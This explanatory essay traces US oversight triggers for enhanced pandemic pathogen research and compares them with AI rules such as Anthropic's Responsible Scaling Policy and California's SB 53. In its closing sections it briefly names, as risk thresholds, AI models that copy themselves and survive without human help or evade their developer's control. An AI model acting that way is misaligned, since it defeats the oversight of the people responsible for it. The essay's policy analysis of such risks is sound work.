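# How enhanced pandemic pathogens and general-purpose AI differ as subjects of severity-based oversight

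## What is a severity-based trigger, and how does the one for pathogens work?

A severity-based trigger is a rule that requires extra review of an activity, or a halt to it, because of how bad the possible outcome is, without an estimate of that outcome's overall probability. For example, since 2013 the US government has put certain proposals to alter dangerous viruses through a special review before paying for them, and in July 2026 it ruled out paying for the most dangerous kind. These rules cover enhanced pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens that researchers have changed so that they could cause a pandemic. Lawmakers and companies have since written rules with a similar structure for general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do many different tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for.

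Severity is how much harm an event would do if it happened, and likelihood is the chance that it happens. Analysts usually multiply the two to measure risk, so a tiny chance of enormous harm can count as much as a high chance of modest harm. A trigger is a condition that takes a project out of the ordinary process and sends it to extra reviewers. Meeting that condition doesn't necessarily decide whether the project goes ahead.

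For a pathogen experiment, the likelihood has several parts:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{made}) \times P(\text{released}) \times P(\text{spreads}) \times \text{harm}$$

P(made) is the chance that the research produces a dangerous pathogen. P(released) is the chance that the pathogen, once made, reaches people outside the laboratory through an accident, a theft or deliberate use of the published results. P(spreads) is the chance that it then spreads beyond control. Biologists can say something useful about the first and third probabilities, but the second is hard to estimate.

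The US government commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks of "gain-of-function" research, a loose name for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait. Casagrande (2016) presented the firm's eight-month study in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The study measured how much riskier work with an altered pathogen is than work with the natural one. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, then had to turn the study into advice. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) explains that Gryphon assessed only relative risk because there was too little data on the accidents that might start an outbreak to include their probability. Gryphon could model how a released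 pathogen would spread. For deliberate attacks, it started the model with one or ten people already infected, because nobody had any way to estimate how likely such an attack was.

Relative risk cannot substitute for the missing estimate of absolute risk. For example, a tenfold increase in a hypothetical one-in-ten-million yearly chance of escape would still leave it at one in a million, whereas doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance would be worrying. The NSABB Working Group made the same point without these figures, and added that a twofold difference might be only noise. The choice of baseline also mattered. Gryphon first compared altered pandemic influenza with the 1918 strain, and almost nothing looks much worse than that virus. The data had not improved much nine years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing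 for the US Congress, notes that reporting rules vary between institutions and that no single repository collects laboratory incidents.

Treating the unknown term in the formula as zero would be reckless, and good accident statistics on pandemic pathogens would be available only after accidents had happened. The NSABB Working Group called the risks "uncertain but potentially significant" and reasoned that making such a pathogen might add a small risk of a pandemic that had not existed before. It considered this enough to justify a review before funding. The argument relies on the fact that a needless review, which wastes some months and paperwork, does far less harm than a pandemic, which cannot be undone.

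An obvious objection to severity-based triggers is that someone can imagine almost any experiment causing a catastrophe, so a rule that covered every imaginable disaster would require review of nearly all of microbiology. Most of the wording of the US triggers is meant to prevent this.

### The H5N1 papers

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces those attempts back to a dispute over two influenza manuscripts. The NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) lists Epstein as the White House official who was to coordinate the government's policy work on the subject, so Epstein knows the history firsthand.

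In late 2011 the NSABB received two draft papers on H5N1 avian influenza. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Two research groups had produced forms of it that could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. The board had no power over publication, but it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without certain details that it thought a malicious reader could use. In March 2012 it reversed itself and backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The board said that legal and logistical barriers to redaction were part of the problem.

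Meanwhile 39 influenza researchers, including the lead authors, had agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The episode was so awkward because it came late. The viruses already existed and the papers were written, so people could only argue about who should be allowed to read them. Epstein observes that the United States had no general policy for deciding whether such work should begin.

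The first policy to follow, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, did not quite fill that gap. Issued in March 2012, it covers dual use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life sciences research whose results somebody could misapply, with little or no change, to cause serious harm. Its trigger consists of two lists and a judgement. The first list names 15 agents and toxins, among them highly pathogenic avian influenza, Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The second names seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. If a project involves a listed agent and produces, aims to produce or "is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect, officials decide whether it meets the definition of DURC. They assess its risks and benefits only after making that decision.

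This would have covered the H5N1 experiments, but Epstein finds the policy both too broad and too shallow for the problem that prompted it. It applied to much more than pandemic viruses, and it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with far smaller stakes.

### Trigger, criteria, higher review

In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a framework that covered only H5N1 research. According to Epstein, later policies kept its three-part structure: a trigger that identifies which research is covered, criteria that the research must meet, and a review above the level of the agency that wants to fund it.

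The 2013 trigger applied only to projects reasonably expected to make H5N1 viruses transmissible among mammals by respiratory droplets. Those projects then had to meet all seven of a demanding set of criteria. Among other things, the research question had to matter greatly to public health, no safer method could be available to answer it, the safety and security risks had to be manageable, and the virus had to be one that natural evolution could produce. A department-level review followed, because an agency that already favors a proposal is a poor judge of its dangers. The agency could not fund a project without the department's approval, but it could still decline to fund an approved one.

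This division of labour allows a trigger to be crude, because it only has to sort proposals into two groups. Reviewers do the difficult weighing afterwards, when they have a particular laboratory and experiment to consider.

The rule named only H5N1, so it did not cover another avian influenza, H7N9, that raised the same fear within weeks. Chinese health authorities reported deaths from H7N9 in early 2013, and the department extended the framework to cover it that August. In 2014 federal laboratories disclosed a series of safety lapses, including shipments of live anthrax bacteria and forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of the lapses involved enhanced pathogens, but in October the White House responded by pausing new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. This policy also relied on a list of viruses, and its scope was unclear. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told the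 NSABB that many researchers had stopped work without knowing whether the pause applied to them.

### From a list to a description

In May 2016, the board proposed its own trigger, which dropped the names and covered any research that could reasonably be expected to generate a pathogen with both of two attributes. First, the pathogen was likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among humans. Second, it was likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death.

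The NSABB Working Group defined "highly transmissible" as able to keep passing from person to person. Spread counts as uncontrollable if little can be done beyond isolating patients, for example because people lack immunity or there are not enough drugs and vaccines. "Highly virulent" means able to cause severe disease or kill a large share of those infected. Whatever the starting material, the trigger covers projects that add one attribute to a pathogen that already has the other, as well as projects that produce both in separate steps.

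Epstein calls this the first definition in the field to be based on risk instead of a list. It would have covered H7N9 without an amendment. It is also much harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a virus is on a list of 15, but the working group conceded that it takes expert judgement to decide whether an organism that does not yet exist would spread uncontrollably.

Some researchers objected to the phrase "reasonably anticipated", arguing that if they could know what an experiment would produce, they would not need to run it. Epstein replies that a rule that applies before an experiment has to rest on a forecast, and that the only alternative to anticipating reasonably is anticipating unreasonably. His reply answers the objection in principle but leaves open how confident a scientist has to be in the forecast.

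In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* adopted the board's two attributes almost unchanged and set eight principles for the review. This guidance is the basis of the P3CO framework, named after "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It made two important changes to the trigger. First, it covers only pathogens that result from an *enhancement* of transmissibility or virulence, which excludes natural viruses, however dangerous. This also resolved a problem that Corey Meyer of Gryphon had raised with the NSABB, which was that the 2016 wording, on its face, covered trivial changes to an already terrible virus that made it no worse. Second, the guidance exempted surveillance and vaccine work. The board had said such work would generally not qualify, but had insisted that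 any study yielding a pathogen with both attributes would.

The guidance was not binding, and only the health department acted on it. In December 2017, the department introduced a process that *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a summary from its preparedness office (ASPR), describes as a multidisciplinary review before funding. Four projects went through the review in seven years.

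The virus that causes COVID-19 spread very easily and did enormous damage, though it killed a fairly small share of the people it infected. A strict reading of "highly virulent" might have excluded such a virus, so in 2023 the board recommended covering pathogens of moderate as well as high transmissibility and virulence. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) followed much of this advice. It merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one document with two categories. Category 1 kept the older method of listed agents and listed effects, with longer lists. Category 2 covered enhanced pandemic pathogens and used three tests: the work involves or would produce a pathogen with pandemic potential, it would enhance that pathogen in one of several ways or revive an extinct one, and the result may pose "a significant threat" to public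 health, health systems or national security. A pathogen that caused only moderate disease could now qualify. The policy also dropped the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

The 2024 policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", which had been left undefined. An outcome meets the definition if experts in the relevant science would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident of it, but an outcome they consider technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. The definition gives no numerical threshold between these two limits, so experts can read it correctly and still disagree. For a pathogen that could kill millions, one expert may well think a one-in-a-hundred chance deserves a review, while another considers the same odds highly unlikely and does not submit the work for one.

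### The policy of July 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it, and on 7 May the National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew its notice implementing the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), introduced the category of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which covered work that "could result in significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes.

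The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven outcomes, which in general terms are these:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- undermining immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
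- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- re-creating an agent that has been eradicated or gone extinct

These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but they are no longer limited to its list of 15 agents. They now apply to any biological agent, including those that harm only crops or livestock. Because researchers change traits like these in a great deal of ordinary microbiology, separating dangerous research from routine research depends almost entirely on the remaining condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

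The U.S. government defines that phrase as an event with a substantially negative outcome for one or more critical areas, including public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. Its examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller harms in several sectors can add up to a significant one. The definition gives no number of deaths or sum of money, and "substantially" is little clearer than "significant". Its notion of severity is also much broader than that of the 2017 guidance, which counted only the threat of a human pandemic.

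The trigger has two levels. A project is DGOF research, which federal agencies may not fund, if it could have the grave consequences and it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. It is *potential* DGOF research if it could have the same consequences and "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. A single independent review body for the whole government must examine such research first. The definition of "reasonably anticipated" remains almost word for word, but it now defines "has the potential", a phrase that appears in neither test. "Substantial risk" is presumably a higher bar than "could potentially". The agencies will have to work out how either relates to a "non-trivial likelihood".

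The U.S. government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. That description fits the change to the DURC rules, but the board had made the same shift for pandemic pathogens ten years earlier. The rest of the three-part structure changed more. Reviewers used to ask whether a dangerous project was worth doing. Now their first task is to make sure that the project is not DGOF research, and applicants' plans must include changes to the experiment that keep it outside that category. Benefits still count, in the risk-benefit assessment and in a footnote on medical countermeasures, but the old list of criteria is gone and the new body is to write its own. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, work already flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency has its own rules in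 place.

### Where likelihood comes in

"Severity-based" is a slightly misleading label for all of this, because every version of the trigger has a test of likelihood built into it.

| Version | How likely must the dangerous result be? | How bad must it be? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | Produced, aimed at or reasonably anticipated | One of seven effects in one of 15 agents, and a significant threat if misapplied |
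| 2013 H5N1 framework | Reasonably anticipated | H5N1 influenza that spreads among mammals by respiratory droplets |
| 2016 board proposal | Reasonably anticipated | Likely highly transmissible and likely highly virulent in humans |
| 2017 P3CO guidance | Anticipated | The same two attributes, as the result of an enhancement |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Reasonably anticipated, meaning a non-trivial likelihood | Uncontrollable spread, at least moderate disease, and a significant threat |
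| 2026 policy | Sought, achieved or a substantial risk (ban); could potentially result (review) | Could have significant negative societal consequences |

The middle column corresponds to P(made) in the formula. The right-hand column covers the harm and, in the pandemic versions, P(spreads). Neither column includes P(released), so an applicant cannot avoid review under these triggers by arguing that the laboratory is too secure for the pathogen to escape.

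That question comes up later, in the review. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's 2017 principles require the investigator and the institution to have shown that they can do the work safely and securely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches. The U.S. government's 2024 policy kept that requirement and let law enforcement and intelligence agencies contribute information. The reviewers have no better accident statistics than Gryphon had, but they can look at a particular laboratory's building, training records and staff list and ask for changes, which a general estimate for all laboratories would not allow.

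A virologist can often judge from a proposal what kind of virus the work is likely to produce, even before anyone has decided where to store it. The chance of a leak or theft is harder to judge because it depends on locks, habits and other people's intentions. It makes sense to leave that chance out of the trigger, so that a guess about it doesn't decide whether a proposal gets a closer look.

It also depends heavily on a forecast of what the experiment will make, and the scientist applying for funding is the first to give that forecast. This was true in the board's 2016 proposal and the 2024 policy, and it is still true under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, although the scientist must now attest to the forecast in writing.

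## How well has the trigger worked for pathogen research?

The trigger has worked badly so far, first catching too little and then too much. Under the P3CO trigger, almost nothing went to review for seven years. Then in 2025 a much broader definition led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which experts do not usually regard as a pandemic threat. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the American system was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world, so these failings should not be blamed on an unusually lax regulator.

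### Four reviews in seven years

According to Epstein, four projects went through P3CO. Two had been frozen by the 2014 funding pause and reached the health department in 2018. The department approved both, with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The third, proposed in 2019, combined work on enhanced pathogens with other research, and only the other research was funded. The fourth, which arrived in 2024, was mainly work on enhanced pathogens, and the department did not approve it.

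None of the work on enhanced pathogens went ahead as first proposed, so the review was more than a formality. Four cases are too few to show much else. For example, the White House guidance required projects to satisfy its eight principles, while the department's own framework only required reviewers to "consider" them. Epstein notes that nobody knows whether this weaker-sounding wording affected any decision.

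The low number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. It may be a problem, because a survey from the last year of P3CO suggests that many institutions were doing this kind of work.

Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, contacted 1,096 people in March and April 2024 through a biosafety association and NIH's list of contacts for the committees that oversee biological safety at research institutions. About half replied, and the analysis covered the 520 who worked in the United States. They were asked whether their workplace did research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the P3CO term. Of the 361 who answered this question, 63 said yes, 254 said no and 44 did not know.

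Some of the 63 may work at the same institution, but Epstein thinks the answers point to many tens of institutions, even though there was less than one review a year. He offers two explanations for the gap, neither of which he finds very reassuring. Either the respondents thought the category was much broader than it is, or the vast majority of the research that P3CO formally covered never reached the reviewers.

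Some misunderstanding is likely. "May generate" is a lower bar than "reasonably anticipated to generate". Gillum and colleagues also use the term loosely in their article, to include potential pandemic pathogens that nobody has enhanced. Some respondents may have done the same, and others may have been thinking of privately funded work, which P3CO did not cover.

Still, the gap would disappear only if nearly all of the 63 were wrong. If nine in ten were wrong, about six would still be right, and an institution can have several such projects at once. To settle the matter, somebody would have to go back to these institutions and look at what their laboratories were doing.

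### The Wuhan grant

For one project, the public can see how an agency decided that the extra review was not needed. NIH funded "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence", which included work on modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. When the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, people asked whether a laboratory had started it. Epstein wrote in 2025 that there was no definitive evidence either way. NIH has said that the project's viruses were too different genetically to have produced the pandemic virus. One can ask whether the grant should have gone to a higher review without knowing where the pandemic came from.

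NIH twice decided that the work fell outside the oversight policy then in force. When it first awarded the grant, that policy was the 2014 pause, which applied to work that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals by the respiratory route. By the time of the renewal, P3CO had replaced the pause.

Both times, NIH added the condition that the Wuhan researchers stop and report back if a modified virus grew in culture to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified virus.

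The condition was sensible in one respect, because it replaced a forecast with a measurement. But it measured growth in a laboratory culture, which is at best a rough guide to what the P3CO trigger concerned, spread and severity in humans. It also depended on the researchers to take the measurement and report it. The condition is in some tension with the rulings, because an agency that plans for a tenfold jump in growth evidently thinks one is possible. That doesn't settle whether a dangerous result was likely enough to be "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that was still undefined.

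The argument became a shouting match at a Senate hearing on 20 July 2021. Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Epstein attributes the quarrel to the two men using the phrase differently. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work did, while Fauci meant research that required P3CO review, and NIH had ruled that the Wuhan work did not require it.

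Better terminology would have ended that exchange but settled little. The P3CO guidance had already replaced "gain-of-function" with a definition based on transmissibility and virulence, and people still disagreed about whether the Wuhan work met it. Epstein concludes that NIH was within its rights because the trigger required so much subjective judgement. This defense of NIH is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the trigger, since the wording could have supported a ruling either way.

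Another problem was that NIH itself decided this grant did not need department-level review. That review was meant to keep a funding agency from judging its own projects.

### Forty suspended projects

The executive order of May 2025 created the opposite problem. NIH required its grant holders to search their projects for dangerous gain-of-function research by 30 June, and in July it suspended funding for 40 experiments. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list of experiments, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

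The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) carries a translated *Science* report, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), that gives more detail. About half of the 40 projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and did not use pathogens directly. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter whose signatories were "alarmed" by the suspensions and argued that the work was already closely scrutinized.

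The order caught tuberculosis research because two of the seven outcomes it lists, resistance to treatment and disruption of immunity, are ordinary subjects in research on the disease. Only the test of "significant societal consequences" could have kept such studies out.

The contrast between four reviews and forty suspensions is of limited significance because P3CO covered only pathogens that could cause a human pandemic, so its trigger was bound to catch less. But the suspensions still show that a broader trigger would not have been enough to fix P3CO, since it can also stop a good deal of work that has little to do with pandemics.

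### The reception of the 2026 policy

The U.S. government says the July 2026 policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". It also says the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) emphasizes in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research and comes with strong enforcement. According to 虎嗅网, he also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own work.

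An expert quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The Wuhan grant is a reasonable answer. A body outside NIH might have made the same two rulings, but nobody could have accused it of protecting its own grant.

The claim that the new policy is clear is harder to defend. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, finds the policy hard to interpret and thinks it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The remark appears in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' excerpt of the *Science* report. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy, which the new one replaced, an A minus and found it much clearer and more specific than the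 guidance before it.

Several experts had called the executive order vague and overly broad by May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but the new policy keeps most of the order's language.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, goes further than Lipsitch and believes the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The government's own account contradicts this claim about motive, but vague rules can discourage research even if nobody intended them to. Gronvall also repeats the old objection that scientists can't always predict the result of an experiment. This objection is stronger now than it was under P3CO, because a scientist who predicts wrongly can face much worse consequences.

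In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warns that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and better training. These would make accidents less likely but do little to stop someone from misusing published results.

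Nobody can yet say which side has the better forecast, because the main parts of the policy are not in operation. Federal agencies had 90 days to set up the independent review body. The deadline was 18 October 2026, or 26 October according to *Science*, which is 90 days after the policy's public release on 28 July. As of early December, the government did not appear to have announced the body or its members.

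The U.S. government policy sets two conflicting deadlines for the agencies' guidance. One section gives the agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, which will end in mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, included NIH notices as recent as 16 November but no NIH guidance on this policy. It advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

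The delay matters because the 2025 suspensions stay in force until both the guidance and the review body exist. The 40 projects have now been on hold for well over a year, and 虎嗅网 reports that NIH has paused at least several more. In practice, a rule requiring extra review acts as a ban until there are reviewers. Similarly, the October 2014 pause was meant to allow time for deliberation but lasted more than three years. Epstein points out that it never ended for departments that did not set up their own review process.

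### Relying on scientists to report themselves

Even a perfectly clear trigger has no effect if nobody reports the project. The scientist who makes the first forecast and the institution that checks it both stand to receive the funding, so both have a reason to conclude that the project is harmless.

Mistakes about whether research meets the trigger may be honest as often as they are self-serving. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, the 44 people who did not know whether their workplace did this kind of research were mostly professionals responsible for tracking it. Of the 520 respondents, 68 worked at an institution with only one biosafety or biosecurity practitioner, and 19 at one with none. Institutions with larger teams had more effective channels for reporting violations, such as anonymous hotlines. A system that relies on self-reporting will therefore work better at a large research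 university than at a small company, even if both are equally honest.

The U.S. government has tried to fix this with more checks and penalties. Under the policy, applicants must submit a written statement, and a designated official at their institution must certify that the application is truthful. The funding agency then looks for projects that both missed. A scientist whose ongoing research may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop the work immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, so violations can lead to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

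An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalty can apply even for failing to recognize that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous. According to 虎嗅网, Segal worries that rules like these will drive scientists away from valuable research.

For now, a scientist who flags a borderline project risks having it paused with no end date, and one who stays silent risks five years without federal support, so the easiest way to avoid both is to study something else.

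A less conspicuous provision, which could prove more useful, lets the review body randomly audit up to a quarter of each year's declarations that a project is *not* potentially dangerous. Consistent audits would produce the first real estimate of how much research the trigger misses, which neither the P3CO record nor the survey can provide. But the audits are optional, and the review body doesn't seem to exist yet.

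### Research outside the rules

Some research escapes review because the rules don't apply to it, even when their wording is clear and everyone involved is honest. All of the US policies have been conditions on federal funding. A company that enhances a pathogen with its own money, or a foreign laboratory with no American grant, could start the same pandemic without triggering review under these policies.

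The 2026 policy narrows this gap a little. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must now check all of its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report any potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder once a year. But the prohibition still covers only federally funded work. The U.S. government strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight and warns that they may otherwise lose the chance of federal money later. It acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new statute.

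Epstein also found two biological gaps in the 2024 policy. It covered only changes to existing pathogens, so it did not cover turning a harmless microbe into a dangerous one or building a pathogen unrelated to any known one. The 2026 policy partly closes the second gap. It names mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and it applies when scientists propose to make an agent they have designed on a computer. It is less clear whether the policy covers work that starts with a harmless microbe, because its definition of a biological agent requires that the agent be capable of causing harm.

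Extending the rules to private laboratories would make the problem of wording worse. Epstein suggests that the health and agriculture departments might be able to extend them without a new statute by adding enhanced pandemic pathogens to the "select agents", a list of dangerous organisms and toxins that are regulated regardless of who funds the research. The departments would have to describe these pathogens by their transmissibility and virulence, since nobody can name a pathogen that does not exist yet. Epstein warns that courts might find such a description too subjective, because constitutional due process requires that people be able to understand what a law prohibits. An agency has more freedom when it only attaches conditions to its own grants. The existing select agent rules largely avoid the problem by naming organisms or describing them very specifically, but US policy on pandemic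 pathogens has been moving away from that approach since 2016.

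## What has AI oversight borrowed from the pathogen rules?

AI oversight has openly borrowed only the system of biosafety levels from biology, but most enacted AI rules look more like the enhanced-pathogen trigger.

The borrowing began in September 2023, when Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", which Anthropic said it had modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which it considers a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the EU.

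### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Biosafety levels are four grades of laboratory containment. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*. Level 3 is for agents that can kill people who breathe them in, including the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus, and most of these have no vaccine or treatment. Each level has its own practices, equipment and building features. A federal manual gives advice on particular organisms, so a scientist can look up how to grow tuberculosis bacteria safely. For an unfamiliar microbe, the laboratory has to assess the risk itself and err on the side of caution.

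Anthropic's levels also matched dangers to precautions. Level 1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much more helpful than a search engine. A model needed level 3 precautions if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately using it to cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model had directly caused. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it lacked the precautions a model required.

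Some of these precautions guarded against theft or escape of the model, much as a laboratory contains a virus. Others governed how the public could use the model. These have no counterpart in the biosafety levels, because laboratories do not offer the public access to the dangerous pathogens they study.

Anthropic itself pointed out the main weakness of the analogy between biosafety levels and AI levels. The top biosafety levels include particular pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. The company, which called the exercise "building the airplane while flying it", therefore left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

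Biosafety levels specify how a laboratory should contain an organism. They give little guidance on whether anyone should create a new one, which is the question the enhanced-pathogen trigger addresses. That trigger has to describe a pathogen by what it would do, because a pathogen that doesn't exist yet can't be listed. Anthropic's definition of level 3 likewise described an effect on the world rather than naming a model.

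AI developers have an advantage over virologists in that they can test a model during training, so they need not rely entirely on a forecast made before the work begins. For example, Anthropic's 2023 test for self-replication set the threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. This is closer to the tenfold-growth condition on the Wuhan grant than to anything in the P3CO trigger. Like that condition, it relies on the people doing the work to measure the result.

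### What became of the levels

Anthropic dismantled much of the system over the next two and a half years. In October 2024 it restricted the term "AI Safety Level" to sets of safeguards and moved the description of dangerous models into separate capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards or review. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Two months later it first applied the level 3 safeguards.

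The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy. The company reported that level 3 had been feasible and had led it to develop better safeguards. But the later levels were still largely undefined, and one company might be unable to provide the protections Anthropic had sketched for them. Anthropic considered defining levels 4 and 5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

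The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and was still current in early December, keeps the levels only as labels for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models, so it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. For instance, once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage, the developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make people significantly more likely to cause such harm.

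This brings Anthropic's policy nearer to the enhanced-pathogen framework, which also describes what needs attention, sets criteria and assigns someone to judge the case. But the two differ greatly in who judges. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and a trust that helps to oversee the company. For pathogen research, the US government has tried since 2013 to take such decisions away from whoever wants the project to proceed. Anthropic requires outside review of its published risk reports in some circumstances, but the reviewers can only criticize.

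The 2026 rewrite also weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone, and commits to delays only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor with a highly capable model. It argues that a careful developer who stops may leave AI development to careless ones. Biosafety levels make no exception for competition, so a laboratory may not work with Ebola on an open bench even if a rival does.

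One current threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, closely resembles the pathogen rules' "reasonably anticipated" standard. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this particular model did not meet the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

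A rule that requires proof would not have allowed this finding. But because the finding is a forecast, it is unclear which precautions should start immediately. For example, the outside review applies to risk reports that cover models already over the threshold, so a finding about future models may not trigger it.

### Severity in AI laws and company policies

California's SB 53 was the first of three state laws on the most capable AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, which excludes damage that builds up gradually.

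The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Like "reasonably anticipated" in the pathogen rules, the words "foreseeable and material" exclude disasters that are merely imaginable. The statute gives no more guidance than P3CO did on how likely a material risk has to be.

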